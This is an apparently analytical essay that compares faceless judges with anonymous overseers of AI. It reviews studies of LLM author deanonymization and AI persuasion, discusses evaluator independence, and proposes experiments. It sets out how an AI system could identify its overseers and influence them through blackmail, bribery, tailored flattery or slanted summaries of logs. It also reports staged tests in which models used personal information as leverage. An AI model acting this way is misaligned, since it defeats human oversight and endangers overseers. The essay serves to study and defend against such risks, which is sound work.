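For judges, the most promising evidence may be in Peru's archives. Peru's civilian courts switched from faceless to named judges in October 1997, when they were holding roughly 50 terrorism trials a month. If that pace continued, there would be about 600 trials in each of the years before and after the switch. The method of choosing judges changed too, so researchers could not entirely separate its effect from that of secrecy. They could reduce the problem by following judges who sat both before and after the change, if someone kept the list of codes that identified them. Colombia's reform of July 1999 is less useful for this question than for studying judges' safety, because other trial rules changed at the same time.

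## Can AI systems identify a hidden overseer?

Even if nobody kept Peru's list of codes, the faceless judges' rulings might still reveal who wrote them. Identifying the author of an anonymous text used to take a skilled investigator hours, if it was possible at all. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now often do it in minutes. This is a problem for any hidden judge who writes rulings, and it may be a bigger one for overseers, because the AI system they are correcting may read what they write and identify them.

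### From a text to a name

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) divides deanonymization into four steps. First, a language model reads what an unknown person has written and extracts clues, such as a city, a former job or a spelling habit. Software then converts the clues into a list of numbers, so that similar people get similar lists, and searches a database of known people for the closest ones. Next, a model compares the best matches in detail and picks one, or none. Finally, it gives its answer a confidence score. The attacker can ignore answers below a chosen score, which makes the remaining identifications more likely to be correct but means that fewer people are correctly identified.

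This method depends more on what people write about than on how they write. A judge who disguised his style could still reveal his identity by repeatedly citing the same obscure precedent.

The researchers first tried a simpler version, an AI agent with web search, on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. These users had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from each profile and asked the agent to identify the person. It named 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, a precision of 90 percent. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues caution that these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link to their LinkedIn pages have little reason to be careful about what they reveal about themselves.

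They also tested the agent on interviews that had been partly redacted to protect people's identities. The AI company Anthropic had published these interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It apparently got nine right and two wrong, and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers had no answer key and checked the matches by hand, so these numbers are less certain.

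Hiding someone among more people protects them less against this kind of search than against guessing. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts using all four steps. At 90 percent precision, they found 68 percent of their targets among 1,000 candidates and 55 percent among 89,000.

The amount a person writes seems to matter more. The researchers also matched Reddit users' comments in a general film forum with their comments in more specialised ones. At 90 percent precision, they identified 3 percent of users who mentioned only one film in both places, but 48 percent of those who mentioned ten or more. A judge who writes one anonymous ruling is much harder to identify than one who writes 50 under the same code.

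### A reviewer on a list of suspects

Someone trying to identify a hidden judge usually starts with a list of possible judges. *ECHO* (Wang and Luo, 2026) tested a similar situation in academic peer review. Many conferences require people who submit papers to review other people's, so an anonymous reviewer's own paper may be among the submissions, along with its authors' reply to reviewers. The ECHO method compares a review with each of these papers and replies on subject matter and writing style. A language model then examines the 20 best candidates more closely.

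Wang and Luo took signed reviews from journals that publish them and removed the names, so that they could check ECHO's results. They tested 298 reviews, with a median of 414 candidate papers per review. ECHO ranked the reviewer's own paper first for 34.6 percent of the reviews, compared with 0.5 percent by chance, and in the top ten for 63.4 percent. The language model cost $2.74 for the whole test, or about a cent per review. With a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, ECHO ranked the right paper first 56.4 percent of the time, for about 48 cents per review.

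Having an AI rewrite the reviews gave reviewers only partial protection. ECHO still ranked the right paper first for 20.5 percent of reviews after they were heavily rewritten into neutral academic English. The rewriting removed more than half of the information in the reviewers' style but almost none in their subject matter. Wang and Luo did not adapt ECHO to the rewritten text, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

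These rates may not apply to courts, or even to conferences. The reviewer's own paper was always on the list, which a real attacker could not be sure of. The journals also covered a wide range of subjects. The reviewer had personally written the reply that ECHO used for comparison, whereas co-authors at a conference often answer together. On the other hand, ECHO had to compare a review with a different kind of text. Someone trying to identify a judge could compare an unsigned ruling with signed ones, which should be easier.

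### What a better guess is worth

In the earlier example, an approach to the right person has a 50 percent chance of success, the verdict is worth 1,000 and the cost is 50. With those numbers, an approach is worthwhile if the attacker has more than a 10 percent chance of having found the right person. In Wang and Luo's test, a random guess has a much lower chance than that of being right, and ECHO's first choice has a much higher one.

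But ECHO finds a paper, which may have several authors. If the attacker cannot tell which of them wrote the review, he has to guess among them.

| How the attacker chooses | Chance of the right person (q) | Value of an approach | Worth the cost of 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.005 | 2.5 | No |
| ECHO, paper with one author | 0.346 | 173 | Yes |
| ECHO, three equally likely authors | 0.115 | 58 | Just |
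| ECHO, four equally likely authors | 0.087 | 43 | No |
| ECHO after heavy rewriting, one author | 0.205 | 103 | Yes |
| ECHO after heavy rewriting, three equally likely authors | 0.068 | 34 | No |
| ECHO with GPT-6 Astra, five equally likely authors | 0.113 | 56 | Just |

Co-authors therefore protect a reviewer about as well as rewriting does, and the two together work better than either alone. But the protection is fragile, because an attacker could often rule out some of the authors, for instance those who work in a different field from the paper under review. A reviewer also needs five co-authors instead of three against the stronger model.

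Judges usually don't have co-authors in this sense. The closest thing is a panel that issues one ruling, like those in Brazil.

### Recognising an author from memory

An attacker may be able to identify a writer without a list of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models a single text and asked who wrote it, without candidates, internet access or other writing to compare. They used 15,136 reviews from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had never released the reviews or the reviewers' names. One of the researchers, who had helped run the conference, carried out this part of the study himself so that his colleagues never saw the reviews.

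Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.4 percent of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier, did so for 48.8 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3 percent. The reviews came from 3,342 people, so even an attacker with the full list of reviewers would have almost no chance of picking the right one at random.

The models did this from what they had learned in training, so cutting an AI system off from the internet, a common precaution, would not stop it from recognising an overseer whose writing it already knew. Many people qualified to oversee advanced AI are machine-learning researchers, like the reviewers in this test.

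The reviewers also wrote in 2020, when no tool like this existed. Colombia's and Peru's secret judges are in a similar position, since some of their unsigned rulings presumably survive in case files and defendants' papers. Anyone with copies could compare them with rulings the same judges later signed. A court that promises a judge permanent anonymity is assuming that future models won't be able to identify the judge.

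Precision matters more to an attacker than the average success rate. Desai and colleagues measured it on recently published texts, including journal reviews, short stories and Reddit comments. Fable 5.2 reported at least 25 percent confidence in about a quarter of its answers, and 87 percent of those were correct. In the illustrative example, an approach based on a guess that is 87 percent likely to be correct is worth 435.

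Individual writers had noticed this ability earlier in the year. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving 125 words from an unpublished draft to Claude Opus 4.7, which correctly named her as the author. ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers. This is only an anecdote, and there were fewer plausible authors to choose from because Piper has published a great deal and the passage was plainly the start of a political column. But the model also identified her from a school progress report and a college application essay she had written 15 years before.

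Stevens, who considers himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet, repeated the test in *Claude knows who you are*. Claude named him from a description of a jiu-jitsu move, though he had hardly written about jiu-jitsu online. He told the model in his prompt that it had identified him before, which may have encouraged it to guess but would not have given it his name.

### Patterns in judges' rulings

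None of these tests used court rulings, but older research shows that judges have recognisable styles. Rosenthal and Yoon (2011), in *Detecting Multiple Authorship of United States Supreme Court Legal Decisions*, counted 63 common words, such as "the", "which" and "not", in more than 1,000 opinions. The use of these words depends very little on the subject of a case. From the counts alone, a simple program could identify which of two justices had written an opinion, with accuracy approaching 90 percent.

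That is accurate enough that it could expose a judge on a small court. Suppose five judges sign their rulings collectively, as in Santa Catarina, and a program compares the true author of a ruling with each of the other four. If the program is right 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it picks the author in all four comparisons about 66 percent of the time. With 58 judges, the size of Colombia's system in 1999, it would pick the author in all 57 comparisons less than 1 percent of the time. These figures are rough because the errors would not be independent, but they suggest that word counts alone would rarely have identified the author on a large court. Lermen and colleagues' results suggest that language models lose much less accuracy as the number of candidates grows.

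Rosenthal and Yoon also found that Justice Anthony Kennedy's style varied more than Justice Antonin Scalia's, possibly because Kennedy let his law clerks do more of the writing. Hidden judges could vary their style by having different clerks draft their rulings, but then more people would know who the judges were.

A judge's decisions may help identify the judge even without the text of the rulings. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) studied 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separated. Zambrano trained 13 models to predict the outcome, each on a single judge's past rulings, and a general model on rulings from many judges. The best single-judge model reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 92.85 percent. The general model reached 82.63 percent, even though it had learned from at least 20 times as many rulings. The single-judge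 models also did not work well on other judges' rulings.

Zambrano takes this as evidence that outcomes depend partly on who is judging. Some of the pattern could reflect the court or region instead, since most of the 13 judges sat in a single city. The single-judge models were also tested on few rulings, in some cases only about 60. He did not try to identify a judge from a ruling, which is harder than predicting how a known judge will rule. But if judges decide similar cases in consistently different ways, a long enough series of anonymous decisions could help identify one of them.

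### France's ban on profiling judges

Zambrano had to replace the judges' names with random French words before he could look at their decisions, because French law bans reusing the names of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their jobs. The ban has applied since 23 March 2019, and offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to €300,000.

France's ban on analytics of judges' decisions was a compromise. The country was preparing to put its court rulings online and had decided to leave judges' names in them, except where publishing a name would endanger someone's safety or privacy. The rationale for an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, was that this openness should not lead to the profiling or ranking of judges. McCann FitzGerald's *France Bans Analytics of Judges’ Decisions* reports that the Constitutional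 Council upheld the law. *Nouvel article 149 de la Constitution*, a presentation on publishing judgments, sets out the dispute over naming judges: names can expose judges to pressure and help litigants shop for a favourable court, but they also make judges' practices more transparent and are useful to lawyers.

The law probably deters companies that want to sell rankings of judges, but it is much less likely to deter a drug cartel, which already risks longer sentences for bribery and murder. It also doesn't remove what a language model has already learned from published rulings, and the threat of prison doesn't deter an AI system. The law does stop researchers and journalists from showing that a particular judge treats some defendants unfairly. French judges are named but partly shielded from scrutiny, which gives them little protection from violence and weakens the public accountability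 that naming judges is supposed to provide.

Some French judges want to go further. In February 2025 the justice minister asked a working group whether the arrangement was still suitable. USM (2025), a magistrates' union, called for courts to remove the names of all judges and clerks from published rulings, as Luxembourg does. That would make it harder to collect signed rulings for comparison. An official report published by Vie publique proposes a compromise in which professional users could get less redacted rulings under agreements with France's highest civil and criminal court. Either change would mainly protect judges whose rulings are not already online, because deleting a text does not remove it from existing models.

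### Overseers who give little away

Obscurity can protect overseers from much of this risk. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 how well it knew each ICML reviewer, on a scale from zero to three. It named the reviewer for 76 percent of the reviews by people it rated three, and for none of those by people it rated zero. Similarly, when Piper gave Claude passages by friends who had published little, it could not name the writers. It sometimes guessed other people in their circle, though, which might be enough for an attacker to know where to look.

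Obscurity protects an overseer less if the system can read their other writing. An AI system working inside a company may have access to the company's emails, documents and code comments, which contain writing samples from every employee who might be checking its work. It would then have a list of candidates and samples to compare, as in Wang and Luo's test, but probably with dozens of candidates instead of hundreds.

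Keeping messages short does not guarantee that an overseer stays hidden either. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tried to link anonymous conversations with AI systems to the same users' earlier ones. This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing an overseer's own messages. In a group of about 30 programmers using AI coding tools, the researchers correctly linked at least one conversation for 50 to 75 percent of them. Among 500 to 1,500 users of a general chatbot, they did so for at most about 10 percent. Half of the conversations contained fewer than about 60 words from the user.

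The method also wrongly linked 10 percent of the people who were not in its records. If strangers and known users are equally common, that is about one false match for every correct one on the general chatbot, so an attacker could not rely on the matches. The result for programmers is more worrying. The researchers had removed file paths and project names, but the programmers probably still talked about the same projects repeatedly, as overseers who check the same kind of work every day would.

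Overseers could also have their comments rewritten before the system sees them, though the evidence that this helps is mixed. Pham and colleagues found that rewriting made almost no difference. In a smaller set of private reviews that Desai and colleagues collected, rewriting cut two models' success rate at identifying reviewers from about 41 percent to about 15 percent, which in the illustrative example would still make an approach worth 75. Simple rules, such as not citing one's own work, may help as much. In Desai and colleagues' sample of published journal reviews, Fable 5.2 identified 80 percent of the reviewers who cited their own work and only 17 percent of the rest. If an AI does the rewriting, it should be a different system from the one under review, which would otherwise see the original comments.

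Overseers are hardest to identify when they return only a yes or a no. A single answer reveals almost nothing about who gave it, but a long series might. Suppose one overseer approves 60 percent of borderline requests and another approves 40 percent. A system that knew this would need about 41 decisions to tell them apart nine times out of ten, and more if there were other candidates. If the company assigned a random overseer to each decision and didn't attach a lasting code to their answers, the system couldn't collect a series it knew came from one person. The company could keep a private log of who made each decision, so that managers could still notice an overseer who approved everything.

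Oversight is less useful when the overseer gives only a verdict, because nobody learns what was wrong. An overseer could send the reasons to the developers and only the verdict to the system. But developers often want the reasons so they can use them to train the next version, and the separation stops working once they do.

### A test on real overseers

All of these studies tested whether a model could identify someone when a person asked it to, not whether it would try to identify its overseer on its own initiative. Models rarely refuse such requests. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 declined fewer than 2 percent in Desai and colleagues' study, although Opus 5.5 declined about 9 percent of the comparisons in Wang and Luo's. A model that refuses to tell a user who wrote something may still be able to identify the writer.

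An AI company could directly measure how well a model can identify its overseers. It would recruit, say, 200 people who already evaluate its systems and agree to take part, and have each review the same outputs in four formats: a bare verdict, a fixed form, free comments, and free comments rewritten by another model. A strong model would then try to name each overseer, first from memory, then from a list of 50 names, and finally from the list plus samples of those people's internal writing. Some lists should omit the overseer, so that naming no one is sometimes the correct answer. An outside researcher should hold the answer key, because a leak would identify every participant.

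With 50 names, guessing would identify about four of the 200 overseers. In the illustrative example, an approach becomes worthwhile at 10 percent, or about 20 correct answers, and a test of this size could easily distinguish that from guessing. The company should also report precision for the model's most confident answers, since an attacker would act on those first. It would have to repeat the test with each new model.

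The company could test whether a system would look for its overseer without being asked by giving it ordinary work with identifying clues in the feedback, then checking whether it searched for the person or speculated about them in its written reasoning. If it did neither, that would be weak evidence that it had not identified the overseer, because a system that recognises an author from memory does not need to search and may not write the name down.

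The signed originals that Colombia locked away may be the best record for checking whether a model has correctly identified a faceless judge. Researchers could ask retired faceless judges for permission to test whether a model can match their unsigned rulings to their later work. Some might reasonably refuse, since the people they convicted may still be alive.

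## Can an AI system influence an overseer it cannot name?

A cartel has to find a judge before it can threaten or bribe one, but an AI system can reach an anonymous overseer through the writing that the overseer reads. Hiding the overseer's identity therefore blocks some kinds of influence, but not influence through that writing.

Anonymity makes it harder for an AI system to harm, blackmail or bribe an overseer, but the system doesn't strictly need a name. Violence requires knowing where the person is and having somebody willing to act. Blackmail requires a damaging fact about the person, and in staged safety tests, some AI models have used personal information as leverage against fictional employees. A company username would be enough for blackmail if it led to the overseer's emails. Bribery requires a way to make an offer and pay. A system could address the offer to whoever is reading,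 and a corrupt overseer could also come forward, like a judge who offers to sell a verdict.

An AI system needs a profile of an overseer to tailor flattery to them, including their opinions and the arguments that have worked on them before. It can attach that profile to a code as easily as to a name. It can make a general argument or control what the overseer reads without a profile, as long as it has a channel to them.

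| Means of influence | What the system needs | Does anonymity block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | The person's whereabouts and someone to act | Mostly, unless the threat is to everyone |
| Blackmail | A damaging fact about this person | Mostly |
| Bribery | A way to make an offer and pay | Partly, because the overseer can come forward |
| Tailored flattery or argument | A profile | Only if the system cannot build a profile either |
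| General argument | A channel | No |
| Control over what the overseer reads | A channel | No |

In the earlier inequality, anonymity protects a judge by lowering q, the chance that an approach reaches the right person. An argument in the text under review always reaches the right person, so q is 1 however well the company hides its overseers. If a verdict is worth 1,000 to the system, an argument that changes one decision in 50 is worth 20 on average, and including it takes almost no effort.

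### Persuading strangers

Experiments can test how persuasive an argument can be when the persuader knows nothing about the reader. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which AI systems and people tried to persuade strangers. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

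The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. When 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching with the same AI, it still beat them by 4.1 points.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for years. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

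The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it provided. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were very bad at noticing which partners had made false claims. This is worrying because catching false claims is a large part of an overseer's job.

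Overseers have some advantages over these participants, since they usually know the subject, can check a claim against the records, and have been warned that the system may be wrong. In the experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). But because these figures compare the AI with human persuaders, they are weak evidence of how far expertise protects people from persuasion in general.

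An overseer's approval is also an action, and opinions predict actions imperfectly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by Hackenburg and others, found sizable effects on political behaviour, but the conversations that changed opinions most were not reliably the ones that changed behaviour. Testers who only ask overseers whether they found the system convincing could therefore miss the arguments that get approvals.

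Most of the effect on opinion wears off. Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The fading does little to protect an overseer who approves a request minutes after reading the argument for it, and waiting a few weeks might not be enough. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of talking to one model remained after a month.

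None of these experiments tested what happens when the persuader also controls what else someone reads. An overseer who cannot get through a long activity log may rely on the system's own summary of it. If the summary leaves out an alarming entry, the overseer has no claim about it to dispute. Reading the summary more carefully may not help, just as people who watched the videotaped confession more attentively were still misled by the camera angle.

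### How much does a profile add?

If personal information made AI much more persuasive, hiding it would protect overseers even from argument. Two well-known studies seem to disagree about this.

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper published in a journal in 2025, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 820 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4, then a leading model. Some opponents received basic facts about the person they were debating, such as age, gender and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the people it debated had 81.7 percent higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. If half of those facing a human moved that way, about 65 percent of those facing the informed GPT-4 would. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller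 and could easily have been chance (p = 0.31).

The *Levers* experiments were far larger, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. They measured the average change in opinion and tested personalisation by comparing AI persuaders that tailored their arguments with ones that did not. Tailoring added less than one percentage point. Further training aimed at persuasion increased the models' effect by up to 51 percent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. Holding a conversation instead of sending one written message added about three points.

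The two results conflict less than they seem to. Salvi and colleagues' headline figure compares GPT-4 that had personal information with a human, so it combines the effect of the information with the effect of the persuader being GPT-4. GPT-4 differed clearly from humans with the information and not clearly without it, but this does not show that the information made a difference. The later study is better evidence about the average value of basic personal facts, because it made the relevant comparison with many more people. Argyle et al. (2025) also found that targeted messages were not much more persuasive than a single generic one. They found little benefit from conversation either, so that result is less settled.

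Averages may hide the cases where a profile matters. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes a study in which personalisation alone could do worse than a simple message but worked very well when it guided how the AI presented statistics. Most of these experiments also used thin profiles. A system that had worked with the same overseer for a year could know which of its explanations she had accepted, what she tended to skip and when she was in a hurry. That might be much more useful for persuading her than her age and politics, and the system could learn it without knowing her name. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) studies AI persuaders that adapt to a person's bodily signals.

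Against plain argument, though, limiting the length of the AI's messages would probably protect overseers more than anonymity would. In Hackenburg and colleagues' second experiment, holding the AI to human length and speed reduced its effect by 4.2 points, from roughly 14 to 10. Removing tailoring in the *Levers* experiments would have reduced the effect by less than one point. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and measured political opinions. A short explanation can also leave out something the overseer needs. The choice of model matters too. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

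### Pressure from people

Supporters of anonymity argue that it removes personal leverage, which can do the overseer the most harm. They can accept that it does nothing against a good argument. An overseer who knows the system cannot connect a decision to her family or her private messages can reject its work without worrying about them. This protection is worth having even if such threats are rare, because keeping a name out of the text the system sees takes little effort.

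People connected to the developer may be a more immediate problem. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes an imaginary evaluator who is assessing a company in which his sister holds shares. During the evaluation, she offers him a job at four times his salary, plus equity. The evaluator also worries that he won't be invited to the next evaluation if his report is harsh. Bak-Coleman uses the example to criticize AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators. He argues that its check on employment misses pending job offers, recent jobs and past consulting, and that it cannot stop developers from using future access to pressure evaluators.

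Anonymity could weaken some of this pressure. A company that does not know which assessor wrote a damaging finding cannot offer that person a job or quietly exclude them next time. But it can still exclude the whole organisation or try to buy it, whether or not it knows the names of the staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, one of its outside assessors, and that Goodfire turned it down.

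The developer also usually has to know who the assessors are. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will send staff to work at OpenAI's offices for six weeks. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each of them and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's employees will also meet them in person. Anonymity would therefore hide assessors working inside a company from the public and perhaps from the AI system, but not from the company itself, which has the most obvious interest in their conclusions.

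### Who keeps the list?

Someone has to know who the hidden overseers are, if only to pay them. If the developer keeps the list, its managers can use it, and an AI system with access to the company's files might too. If an outside evaluator keeps it, attackers have more reason to break in. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at its expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to get internal data through a point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. The OpenReview leak shows how many people one fault can expose.

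Conflicts of interest are the other problem because, much as in Peru, people cannot object to a connection they cannot discover. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic to oversee it. The essay relies on public information, including METR's free use of AI companies' models, its sources of funding, and its admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Some of the essay's inferences about funding are speculative, but readers can check them and METR can answer them because the organisation is named.

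Much of Gyges's evidence concerns METR as an organisation, so it would still have been available if METR had hidden its assessors' names. METR's statement also shows that some social ties exist, but an outsider would need names to find out whether the people assessing Anthropic have them. Gyges suggests that METR have an accounting firm publicly review its conflicts of interest, which might work without publishing names. That would be partial concealment with an independent checker, although the firm would depend on staff to disclose their friendships.

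Anonymity is also a bigger problem when the evidence is secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to rely partly on METR's judgment, and its reputation is one of the few things they can use to assess that judgment. If the assessor were unnamed, they would not have its reputation to go on.

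Better methods could make an assessor's identity less important. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. If assessors also publish how they tested each claim, other experts can criticise the tests without knowing who ran them. This works only for what the developer allows assessors to publish.

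### Named organisations and mostly unnamed people

In late 2026 the leading companies chose to name the organisations that had inside access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had access similar to an employee's, and named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and described rules on disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods.

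Naming evaluators lets outsiders question their independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators should disclose and reduce conflicts of interest and should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two firms each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Because Anthropic named Accenture, readers can judge whether it is independent enough, which they couldn't do if Anthropic had announced only "a consulting firm".

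Companies and evaluators are much less consistent about naming individuals. The announcements from Anthropic and Transluce refer only to a team or to staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives the number of employees but not their names. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, and is signed by the "Apollo Research Team".

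METR has published reviews both with and without named contributors. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers part of the August report, lists its contributors at the top, so anyone can see who is responsible for its conclusions. Sixteen days later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) credited only the organisation, as did its October assessment. As with a Brazilian panel's joint ruling, outsiders know which body reached the conclusion but not who argued for it. METR gives no sign that it meant this as protection, and this may just be how it credits larger projects.

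This anonymity provides weak concealment. Gyges reports that METR has about 35 employees, six of whom work inside Anthropic, so an attacker who approached a METR employee at random would have about a 17 percent chance of reaching one of the six. If any of them could change the verdict, the approach would have an expected value of about 86 in the earlier example, against a cost of 50. The attacker could improve those odds by ruling out employees such as accountants and recruiters.

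Public debate has mostly favoured more disclosure. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that the programme falls far short of the access OpenAI had promised. To protect its staff and remain accountable, an evaluator could withhold their names during an assessment and publish them afterwards, as some American courts do with jurors. Later models would have access to the names, but the assessment would be over. This would suit outside assessors better than the company's own overseers, whose work is ongoing.

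### One persuader, three kinds of judge

None of the persuasion experiments varied whether the AI knew who it was trying to persuade when that person was making a decision about the AI's own work. An experiment could vary this with people who already evaluate AI systems. Each would judge whether a piece of work was safe to approve, in cases where the researchers knew the right answer. The same AI model would argue for approval every time, even when the work was bad.

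The researchers would randomly assign each case to one of three conditions. In the first, the model would get the judge's name and everything the judge had published. In the second, it would get only a permanent code for the judge and a record of that judge's earlier decisions and messages. In the third, it would get nothing about the judge. Each judge could take part in all three, because each case would use a fresh copy of the model with no memory of the others. Some cases should have no persuader, so the researchers can measure how often judges approve bad work on their own. The model should be free to flatter and argue, but the researchers would have to rule out threats and bribes.

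The judges should not know which condition they are in. A judge who knew that the model had her name might become more careful or nervous, and the experiment would then measure her reaction to being named instead of the model's use of the name. In the third condition, the researchers should also keep a judge's messages to the model short, because the model might identify an unknown judge from her writing.

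If judges approved bad work 30 percent of the time when anonymous and 40 percent when named, about 350 decisions on bad work in each condition would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a five-point difference would take nearly 1,400 in each condition. The real numbers might be somewhat different because decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other, but a large AI company could collect enough decisions in either case.

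If all three conditions produced similar numbers of bad approvals, anonymity would be useful against threats and bribes but not against persuasion. If only the named judges did worse, companies should hide overseers' names from the system. If judges with a lasting code did as badly as the named ones, companies would have to hide names and also stop the system from building a history of each overseer.
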